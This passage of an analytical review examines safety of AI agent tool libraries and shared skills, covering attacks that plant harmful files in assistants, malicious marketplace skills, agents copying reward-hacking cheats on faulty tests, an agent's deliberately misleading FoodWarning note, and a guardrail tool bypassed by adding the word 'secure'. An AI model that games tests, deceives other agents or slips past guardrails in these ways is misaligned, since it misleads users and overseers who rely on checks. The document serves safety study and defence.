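Lin and colleagues base their version of the argument on the four operations that develop a tool library. Creating a tool adds an ability and sometimes a flaw. Selecting favours the tools that complete the most tasks. Refining extends those tools, and reusing them puts them in settings their makers did not foresee. None of the four removes an ability because it is dangerous, so Lin and colleagues expect a "capability ratchet", in which libraries never lose an ability, however dangerous.

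Harmless tools can also become dangerous in combination. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends email are both ordinary, but an agent with both can send private files to a stranger. Approving each tool separately doesn't check these combinations, and there can be many of them. The 118 functions in Agent S4's selected repository, for example, form 6,903 pairs.

Lin and colleagues tested two open-source assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw, in the versions available in June 2026. Hermes reviews its conversations in the background and turns what it learns into program files, by default without a security scan. OpenClaw stores what it learns as data and holds new capabilities in a queue until the user approves them. They ran each of 40 attacks three times, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. All 40 left a lasting harmful file in Hermes. When the same material arrived by the route that Hermes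 scans, the scanner stopped only one attack. OpenClaw held all 40 in its queue.

These results show how easily harmful tools can get into an unguarded library, but they are less informative about what happens next. OpenClaw's perfect score holds only if users refuse the proposals in the queue, and the paper's conclusion gives a different figure for Hermes's scanner, five of eight attacks stopped. The ratchet claim also concerns many generations of agents, and the tests did not follow a library for that long.

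### Pruned libraries and surviving copies

Libraries do lose tools, so the premise that they never do is too strong. Shen and colleagues' system deletes unhelpful tools, operators at Amazon can withdraw faulty ones, and Agent S4 stopped using its weakest repositories as parents. Lin and colleagues themselves expect libraries to lose safety checks that slow an agent down. The ratchet is more plausible as a claim about which tools survive. Pruning usually removes tools that don't work, so a dangerous tool that works well will stay, and a library could become more dangerous even as it shrinks.

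Pruning also affects only the library, so an agent that has already copied a tool keeps its copy. The best evidence about copies comes from "skills", which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that coding agents such as Claude Code follow with their user's permissions. Developers share skills by copying them from one repository to another. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the dated history of these files on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to trace 2.19 million cases in which a repository acquired a skill. When the source of a copy later changed, only 20.9 per cent of the copies took up the change, and only 11.1 per cent of changes reached every repository that held the same version. By comparison, ordinary copied code takes up security fixes from its source in 47 to 84 per cent of cases.

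The same data contain evidence against the ratchet. Seddik flagged skills that include executable programs, approve their own use of tools in advance or tell the agent to do something risky. These skills had reached 28.6 per cent of repositories, fewer than the 41.1 per cent expected if the flags were scattered at random. Developers who edited their copies added and removed capabilities about equally often. Modified copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it, but this happened because their owners switched to another version of the skill.

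Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) found evidence to the contrary in *Beyond Maliciousness*. They scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and rated how much damage each could do with the access it uses, whatever its author intended. The share of risky skills rose with popularity in both marketplaces, from 35.5 to 42.6 per cent in one and from 62.4 to 69.6 per cent in the other. Users may therefore prefer more powerful skills, as the ratchet predicts. But one of the marketplaces measures popularity by GitHub stars, and Seddik found that stars are almost unrelated to how often other developers copy from a repository. The evidence that powerful tools spread further is mixed, and it reflects the choices of developers more than those of agents.

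### Mistakes that users inherit

The archive function comes from a test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to make a tool, such as one for unpacking an archive. The second was similar but needed more care, for example because the archive might be hostile. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 56 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and 65.5 per cent on average. Lin and colleagues cite this work for a rate of over 76 per cent, but only the worst model, GPT-4o, reached 76.

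On average, the tool was flawed in 34.5 per cent of cases. In another 31 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary precautions. Inspecting only the tools would therefore have missed nearly half of the unsafe results. In a separate example, an agent made a tool that removes names, telephone numbers and other personal details from customer records. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

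These rates do not show how often agents make unsafe tools in ordinary work, because each pair of tasks targeted a known type of weakness. They do not show that keeping the tool made matters worse either, since a model that writes careless code might have done just as badly starting from scratch. The agents also reused their own tools. A different agent would know less about a tool's limits and so might make more mistakes, but it might also notice a flaw the maker had missed.

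Skills are often copied from one another, so inherited flaws could spread widely. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8 per cent had at least one close relative, usually by a different author. They also traced 6,376 relatives of 938 skills that contained security-relevant code, and found the same kind of code in 2,676 of those relatives. Such code is not necessarily faulty, but if it were, someone who found one faulty copy would have no record in the skills to lead them to the others.

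A sound skill can also become harmful without anyone editing it. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that rely on outside software, and 99 per cent of them had at least one component with no fixed version. If the supplier of that component publishes a new version, it may become part of the skill.

### Tools fitted to a score

A library that admits tools by testing them rewards passing the test, and a tool can pass without doing its job properly. For example, an archive function that doesn't check where the files will go is slightly faster than one that does, so a library that scored tools by speed would rank the flawed version higher. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where an agent earns a good score by exploiting a weakness in how its work is graded.

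Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this behaviour spreads among agents that can see one another's work. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. Agents that cheated tailored their code anyway, for example by making it recognise the faulty test and return the expected answer.

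Most of the agents used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

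Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid had planted a single cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

These agents copied a way of behaving. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, and code that gives the expected answer to one faulty test is useless for anything else. The study therefore does not show that flawed tools spread from agent to agent. But a tool library resembles Vaid's record in that each entry shows both a method and that the system accepted it. A bad tool in a library could lower the standard of the tools that agents make next, even if no agent ever runs it. A bad tool that the library has rejected might do the same if agents can still read it.

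Some agents cheated without an example to copy. In teams whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to that sentence in the instructions. Telling agents about a tool library's admission test in the same way might encourage them to make tools that do no more than pass it.

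Other results suggest that the habit does not last long. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39 per cent and 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

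The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from a teammate's code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### A warning meant to mislead

Some harm is intentional. In *TerraLingua*, where agents compete for food, one agent left a note called FoodWarning1, which said that food was reportedly sparse in the south and advised others to look elsewhere. In its private reasoning, the agent said the note was meant "to mislead others into thinking the south is sparse", which would leave the south to itself.

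Other agents could read the note but not the reasoning behind it. Because notes can outlast their makers, a false warning could keep agents away from food long after the agent that benefited had died. Another agent might also believe the warning and copy it into one of the survival guides that agents in *TerraLingua* wrote, and its readers would have even less reason to doubt it. Any agent that reached the note could correct or destroy it, but would first have to discover that it was false. The warning makes this harder by discouraging agents from going to check.

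The agent's reasoning shows what it hoped would happen, but it doesn't show whether anyone believed the note. Deception was also rare in *TerraLingua*. The researchers attribute this to the cooperative habits that language models acquire in training.

### Malicious tools in public collections

Public collections let strangers supply agents with tools. To see whether agents would notice a malicious one, Shao and colleagues hid harmful code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Across 371 samples, the six models' refusal rates ranged from 0.27 to 7.28 per cent. When the researchers told two of the models to assess a project's safety first, both refused about 69 per cent of the time. These models could evidently recognise much of the danger, but they rarely looked for it unless told to.

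Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 that matched, and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157. An earlier survey, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), found risky patterns in about a quarter of 31,132 skills, but Liu and colleagues point out that it could not distinguish malice from mistakes. *Context Matters* (2026) reports the share of skills that three marketplaces' own scans marked as suspicious, and notes that the high figures could mean either many malicious skills or many false alarms.

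| Source | Skills counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious when run, and confirmed by reviewers | 0.16% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Judged malicious or suspicious by a scanner | 5.4% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | Containing risky patterns, including honest mistakes | 26.1% |
| *Context Matters* | Marked as suspicious by the marketplace | 6% to 46.8% |

The lowest figure is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues ran only the skills that already looked suspicious, for at most a minute at a time. The scanner that produced the 5.4 per cent figure relies on language models, and when Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, the verdict stayed the same in only 84 per cent of cases. About a third of the skills it flagged were openly published hacking tools, which security professionals also use for defence. All of these surveys may also miss malicious skills that a marketplace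 removed before the researchers collected their data.

Even a small share of malicious skills can do a lot of damage if someone is trying to spread them. A single actor was responsible for more than half of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Zhu and colleagues mention an incident in January 2026 that brought more than 1,200 into OpenClaw. The collections removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them, which stops new downloads. But installing a skill means copying its folder, so removing it from a collection doesn't delete the copies people have already installed.

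Pandey and colleagues rated 1,621 skills in these collections as having high or critical potential for damage, and four out of five showed no sign of bad intent. These benign-looking skills still matter to the argument that harm builds up, because a later change to such a skill, or a hostile document it reads, could cause it to use its access to harm the user.

### How one flawed tool spreads

A simple calculation shows how checking and copying interact. Suppose ten agents in a very large population have the flawed archive function. Each week, an agent with a copy offers the function to r others on average, and a share c of them examine it and turn it down. Each agent with a copy then has a chance d of discovering the flaw and deleting the copy. The expected number of copies, N, changes from one week to the next as follows:

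N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + r(1 − c)) × (1 − d)

The example sets r at 0.5, so two agents with copies make one offer a week between them. The two values of c come from Shao and colleagues' test with malicious projects: 7 per cent, about the rate the most careful model managed without a warning, and 69 per cent, the rate for models told to check. These rates are only illustrative, because an honest mistake could be easier or harder to spot than deliberately hidden code. The values of d are invented.

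| Offers turned down | Copies deleted each week | Copies after 10 weeks | Copies after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10% | 159 | about 2,500 |
| 7% | 20% | 49 | 239 |
| 69% | 10% | 15 | 22 |
| 69% | 20% | 5 | 2 |

The flawed function dies out only in the last row. In the third row, agents reject more than two thirds of the offers, but ten copies still increase to 11.55 in the first week, and deletions reduce that only to 10.4.

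Suppose that in the first row the maker repairs the original after ten weeks, when there are 159 flawed copies. If 20.9 per cent of them get the same repair, as in Seddik's data, 126 flawed copies remain, and the number is back to 159 within a week. If the share were 84 per cent, which is the best rate for ordinary copied code, only 25 would remain, and the number would take more than six weeks to return to 159.

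Real copying is much more uneven than these averages suggest. In Seddik's data, one skill with guidelines for web design reached 972 repositories through twelve generations of copies, while most acquired skills were never copied again. Seddik fitted a standard statistical distribution to this pattern, in which the share of copies that lead to no others is

(1 + m/k)^(−k)

where m is the average number of new copies per copy, and k is small when a few sources account for most of the copying. Seddik's estimate of k is 0.086. If m is 0.5, about 85 per cent of copies lead to no others. Most flawed tools would therefore soon disappear, but one that got into a collection that many others copy from could spread much faster than the table suggests.

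## The case that tools can be checked before they are passed on

A tool written as code stays the same from one use to the next, so people or other programs can examine it before any agent relies on it. A reviewer reading the archive function, which puts files wherever the archive specifies, can notice that nothing checks the destination. A tester can run it on a hostile archive and see whether it overwrites a file outside the intended folder. The library can record which version each agent used, and its operators can withdraw a faulty version.

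The alternatives to a tool library are harder to check. An agent without a library writes a new program for every archive it unpacks, and usually runs it before anyone can review it. An agent could instead learn to unpack archives through training, but the ability would then lie in billions of numbers inside its model, with no single line to correct. A flawed tool causes the same error wherever agents use it, but one correction can fix the tool everywhere if the agents share one library.

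### How Amazon tests its tools

Kujanpää and colleagues built their tool library at Amazon to replace improvised code. Previously, an agent diagnosing an alarm wrote new queries for every check, and a complex alarm could take more than 100 calls to the language model. The system made the tool for each check as follows:

1. An agent worked through three past cases with known answers, writing whatever code it needed. The system saved the code, the data it received, and whether its answer was right.
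2. A language model read this record together with the written instructions for the check, and wrote a tool.
3. The system ran the tool on 100 to 200 past cases with known answers.
4. If the tool got any wrong, a model diagnosed the failures and the tool-maker rewrote the tool. After at most three rounds, the system kept the version with the most correct answers.

The researchers then tested the tools on a similar number of new cases. When the tool-maker had only the written instructions, 75.7 per cent of its attempts produced a tool that got every new case right. With the record from step 1 and the repairs, the figure was 94.5 per cent. In the library that Amazon uses, 42 of the 44 tools pass every new case. Amazon also uses the other two, which fail on a few unusual cases.

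In production, the median time to handle an alarm fell by 42 per cent when the same model called tools instead of writing code. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8 to 1.8 per cent with one model and from 1.7 to 0.8 per cent with another. Kujanpää and colleagues work for Amazon and run the system, and they withheld the actual times for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot check the saving.

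Their most useful evidence about auditing comes from the logs. A tool returns the same result for the same data, so an unexpected change in its results suggests that the data have changed. One data source switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75, and an agent that reviews the logs noticed the shift. In another case, a field had a different type in production than in testing. Improvised code had silently adapted to the difference, but the tool failed the same way every time, which led the engineers to the cause.

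A third case shows the limits of testing before release. A tool passed its tests even though one data source reported all events so far, while the instructions for the check referred only to current ones. The problem was discovered only because the tool gave so many positive answers in production.

Experts also already knew how to do all 44 of Amazon's checks, an advantage that inventors often lack. A new kind of tool has no past cases with known answers to test it against. When the researchers tried making tools without such cases, 91.6 per cent of the attempts still succeeded, but they needed cases with known answers to measure that success rate.

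### Ability without authority

Besides reviewing code, a system can let agents invent whatever tools they like and separately control what any tool may do. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that runs agents this way. An agent "may change what it can ask for", but this does not change what it has permission to affect.

Every action must meet six conditions at once. The agent's process must be running, hold a permission for the exact file or service, stay within the limits of the current task, satisfy the approval policy, have enough budget left, and use one of the system's checked operations. Even a person's approval cannot make up for a missing permission.

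Suppose an agent may write only to its project folder. It writes the flawed archive function and runs it on a hostile archive that tries to replace a system file. In Zhang's system, a tool an agent writes can reach files only through requests to the software that runs the agent, and that software refuses the request to replace the system file. The system file is safe, but the function still has the flaw, and the archive can still overwrite files in the project folder.

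An agent that loads another agent's tool gains new functions but no new permissions. For example, an agent without access to the payroll cannot open it by loading a payroll tool.

A second rule is that private data carry a label, and an agent can send them only to a recipient cleared for that label. In some cases, a person must also approve the particular message. This helps with the dangerous combination of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email, because the check happens when the data are sent, whichever tools collected them.

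Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks. None of the 119 actions it carried out was unauthorised, and it blocked none that it should have allowed. With a wrapper that passed requests straight to the tools, 20 of 29 actions were unauthorised, but this wrapper was deliberately simple. The only attacks in the scripts were ones Zhang had thought of. The scripts may also not have tested some of the protections hard enough, since switching off one kind of approval check still led to no unauthorised actions.

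Permissions cannot prevent harm from actions an agent is allowed to take. An agent allowed to edit customer records can ruin them, and the system cannot undo changes it has made to the outside world. If an agent is also allowed to run ordinary programs, those programs can act outside the checks.

Agashe and colleagues similarly let Agent S4 rewrite its tools but not the harness that enforces its permissions. In their experiments, however, this harness let the agent run Python code freely on a virtual computer that started fresh for each task. The protection probably came more from the temporary computer than from detailed permissions.

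### Who checks the checkers

Agents can also invent the checks. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write guardrail tools, programs that examine an agent's planned action and report whether it looks dangerous. Their system, EVOLVE, writes a tool for a newly noticed risk and merges it with a similar tool if the library has one. A language model then audits the tool for logical errors and for ten known types of security weakness, such as letting an attacker run commands. The system tries to repair a tool that fails, and discards it if it still fails after three repairs.

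On average, more than 20 per cent of the new guardrail tools had such weaknesses, although the instructions had warned against them, and in one domain the share reached half. Auditing and repairing the tools reduced the share from 44.78 to 8.20 per cent for programming tools written by DeepSeek, and from 15.89 to 1.87 per cent for finance tools written by GPT-4o.

A language model produced those figures, so Yang and colleagues also asked four security researchers to inspect samples without knowing its verdicts. The researchers found weaknesses in 86 of 360 tools from before the repairs and 26 of 360 from after. This is good evidence that the repairs work. The model had missed the weaknesses in 12 of those 86 tools and 6 of those 26.

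But the researchers looked for the same ten types of weakness that the model did, and a guardrail tool can have none of them and still work poorly. One published example, for emails about medical or genetic data, raises an alarm unless the planned action contains a word such as "encrypt" or "secure". An agent could get past it by putting "secure" in the subject line. The word "insecure" would also work, because it contains "secure".

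Yang and colleagues report that this tool could write private data to a log and had a faulty search pattern. But the printed code keeps no log, and the pattern works as written. The repaired version no longer accepts "insecure", but it still treats the word "secure" as a sign of protection. The tool-maker and the auditor are the same language model with different instructions, so they may well miss the same problems.

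The library seems to help. On 252 cases, GPT-4o judged 78.2 per cent correctly with the tools and 62.7 per cent without them. But EVOLVE had built the library while working on those same cases, and the model made about three calls per case with the tools, compared with one without them.

People can end the chain of checkers by inspecting a random sample, which takes the same effort however large the library grows. A sample gives a good estimate of how common ordinary faults are, but it can easily miss a rare catastrophic one. If one tool in a thousand were catastrophic, a sample of 120 would include one only about 11 per cent of the time.

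### What the tests leave out

Most tests, including those for Amazon's tools and Agent S4's, check whether a tool works. A library that tested the archive function only on harmless archives would therefore accept it. To test for harm, someone has to imagine how a tool could go wrong. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest that open-ended search could help with this too, by inventing hostile tests.

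Sheth and colleagues share Lin and colleagues' concern about combinations of harmless parts. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the library. In Agent S4's run on scientific software, its repository grew from 15 functions to 64.

| Functions | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 455 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 41,664 |

If a person needed five minutes for each combination, the 2,016 pairs would take 168 hours. The groups of three would take nearly 3,500 hours, or about 87 working weeks. Adding one more function would add 64 pairs and 2,016 groups of three.

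Reviewers can skip most combinations of functions because they are harmless. If 10 of the 64 functions could read private data and 4 others could send data out, only 40 pairs could leak anything. Zhang's rule about information makes even this list unnecessary, because it checks what an agent tries to send. But the rule prevents only leaks, and two functions that edit the same file could still ruin it when used together.

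Time is another problem. Sheth and colleagues define a failure of safety certification as a case where, for some times t < t′ < t*,

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Here R_t is the harm that an observer expects from an artifact, given what the observer knows at time t, and ε is the maximum acceptable harm. The expected harm is within this limit for the earlier artifact, A_t′, but above it for the later one, A_t*. Approving the tools that exist now therefore doesn't ensure that later ones will be safe. However, novelty alone does not make later artifacts more dangerous. For example, an endless supply of new card games could be hard to predict but harmless.

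### Control and creativity

Stricter review makes a library safer, but it may also stop the inventions that keep the library growing. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between creativity and control. The designer of an open-ended system, like the regulator of an economy, sets incentives and conditions and has only indirect influence over what the system produces.

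Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. This is safer but probably slows progress badly.

The lock pick raises the same problem on a small scale. Both locksmiths and burglars use it, and a reviewer who rejected it would prevent some burglaries. But the lock pick gives people a reason to invent better locks, so rejecting it could end that line of invention.

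Evidence is mixed on whether people can steer open-ended systems. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but that the cane toads people released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. They offer "few confident recommendations". One problem they raise is how to find good inventions without trying a catastrophic one. This is easier with programs than with robots, because an isolated computer can contain most failed tests. But a program for breaking into computers is dangerous as soon as someone can copy it, even if it later fails its review.

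Sheth and colleagues go further and propose a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must make the third worse. Their example is ClawHub, the public collection of skills for the assistant OpenClaw. It grew to more than 5,400 skills within about 60 days of OpenClaw's launch, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This is an example of growth outpacing safety checks, but it does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Better automatic checks might make such a collection safer without slowing its growth or making its skills less novel.

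### Keeping up with invention and recalling copies

A careful reviewer would probably catch the flaw in the archive function. The disagreement is over whether reviewers can keep up when agents invent tools quickly, and whether anyone can withdraw the flawed tools that reviewers miss.

Sheth and colleagues recommend a hierarchy in which monitors that are inexpensive to run screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable reviewers. Suppose agents make 100 guardrail tools a day and people have time to inspect 30. At the rates in Yang and colleagues' samples before repair, a language model would flag about 25 tools, 21 of them correctly, and miss about 3 flawed ones. People could inspect every flagged tool, but the library would still gain around 100 flawed tools a month. If agents made 1,000 tools a day, the model would flag about 250, and people would have to accept most of its verdicts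 without checking them. Stronger models may invent tools faster but also audit them better, and nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

How easily a faulty tool can be recalled depends on how agents get it. At Amazon, the agents call tools from one library, so withdrawing a faulty version there removes it for all of them, though operators have not yet had to go back to an earlier version. Copied skills are harder to recall, since most copies are not updated even when the original is repaired.

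A rule against copying would make tools easier to recall, but it would also take away much of what makes a tool a detached conditional thing, because a tool that its maker can switch off everywhere is not fully detached. Jiang and colleagues also hoped that agents would rework tools into something new, which agents cannot do if they can only call them.

Zhang's system partly solves this problem, because an operator can withdraw permissions instead of code. If the archive function turns out to be dangerous, the operator can revoke the agents' permission to write to important folders, and no copy they hold will be able to write there. An agent cannot regain the permission by restoring a saved state from before the change. But this works only where the operator controls the software that runs the agents, so a copy on a stranger's computer would keep working.
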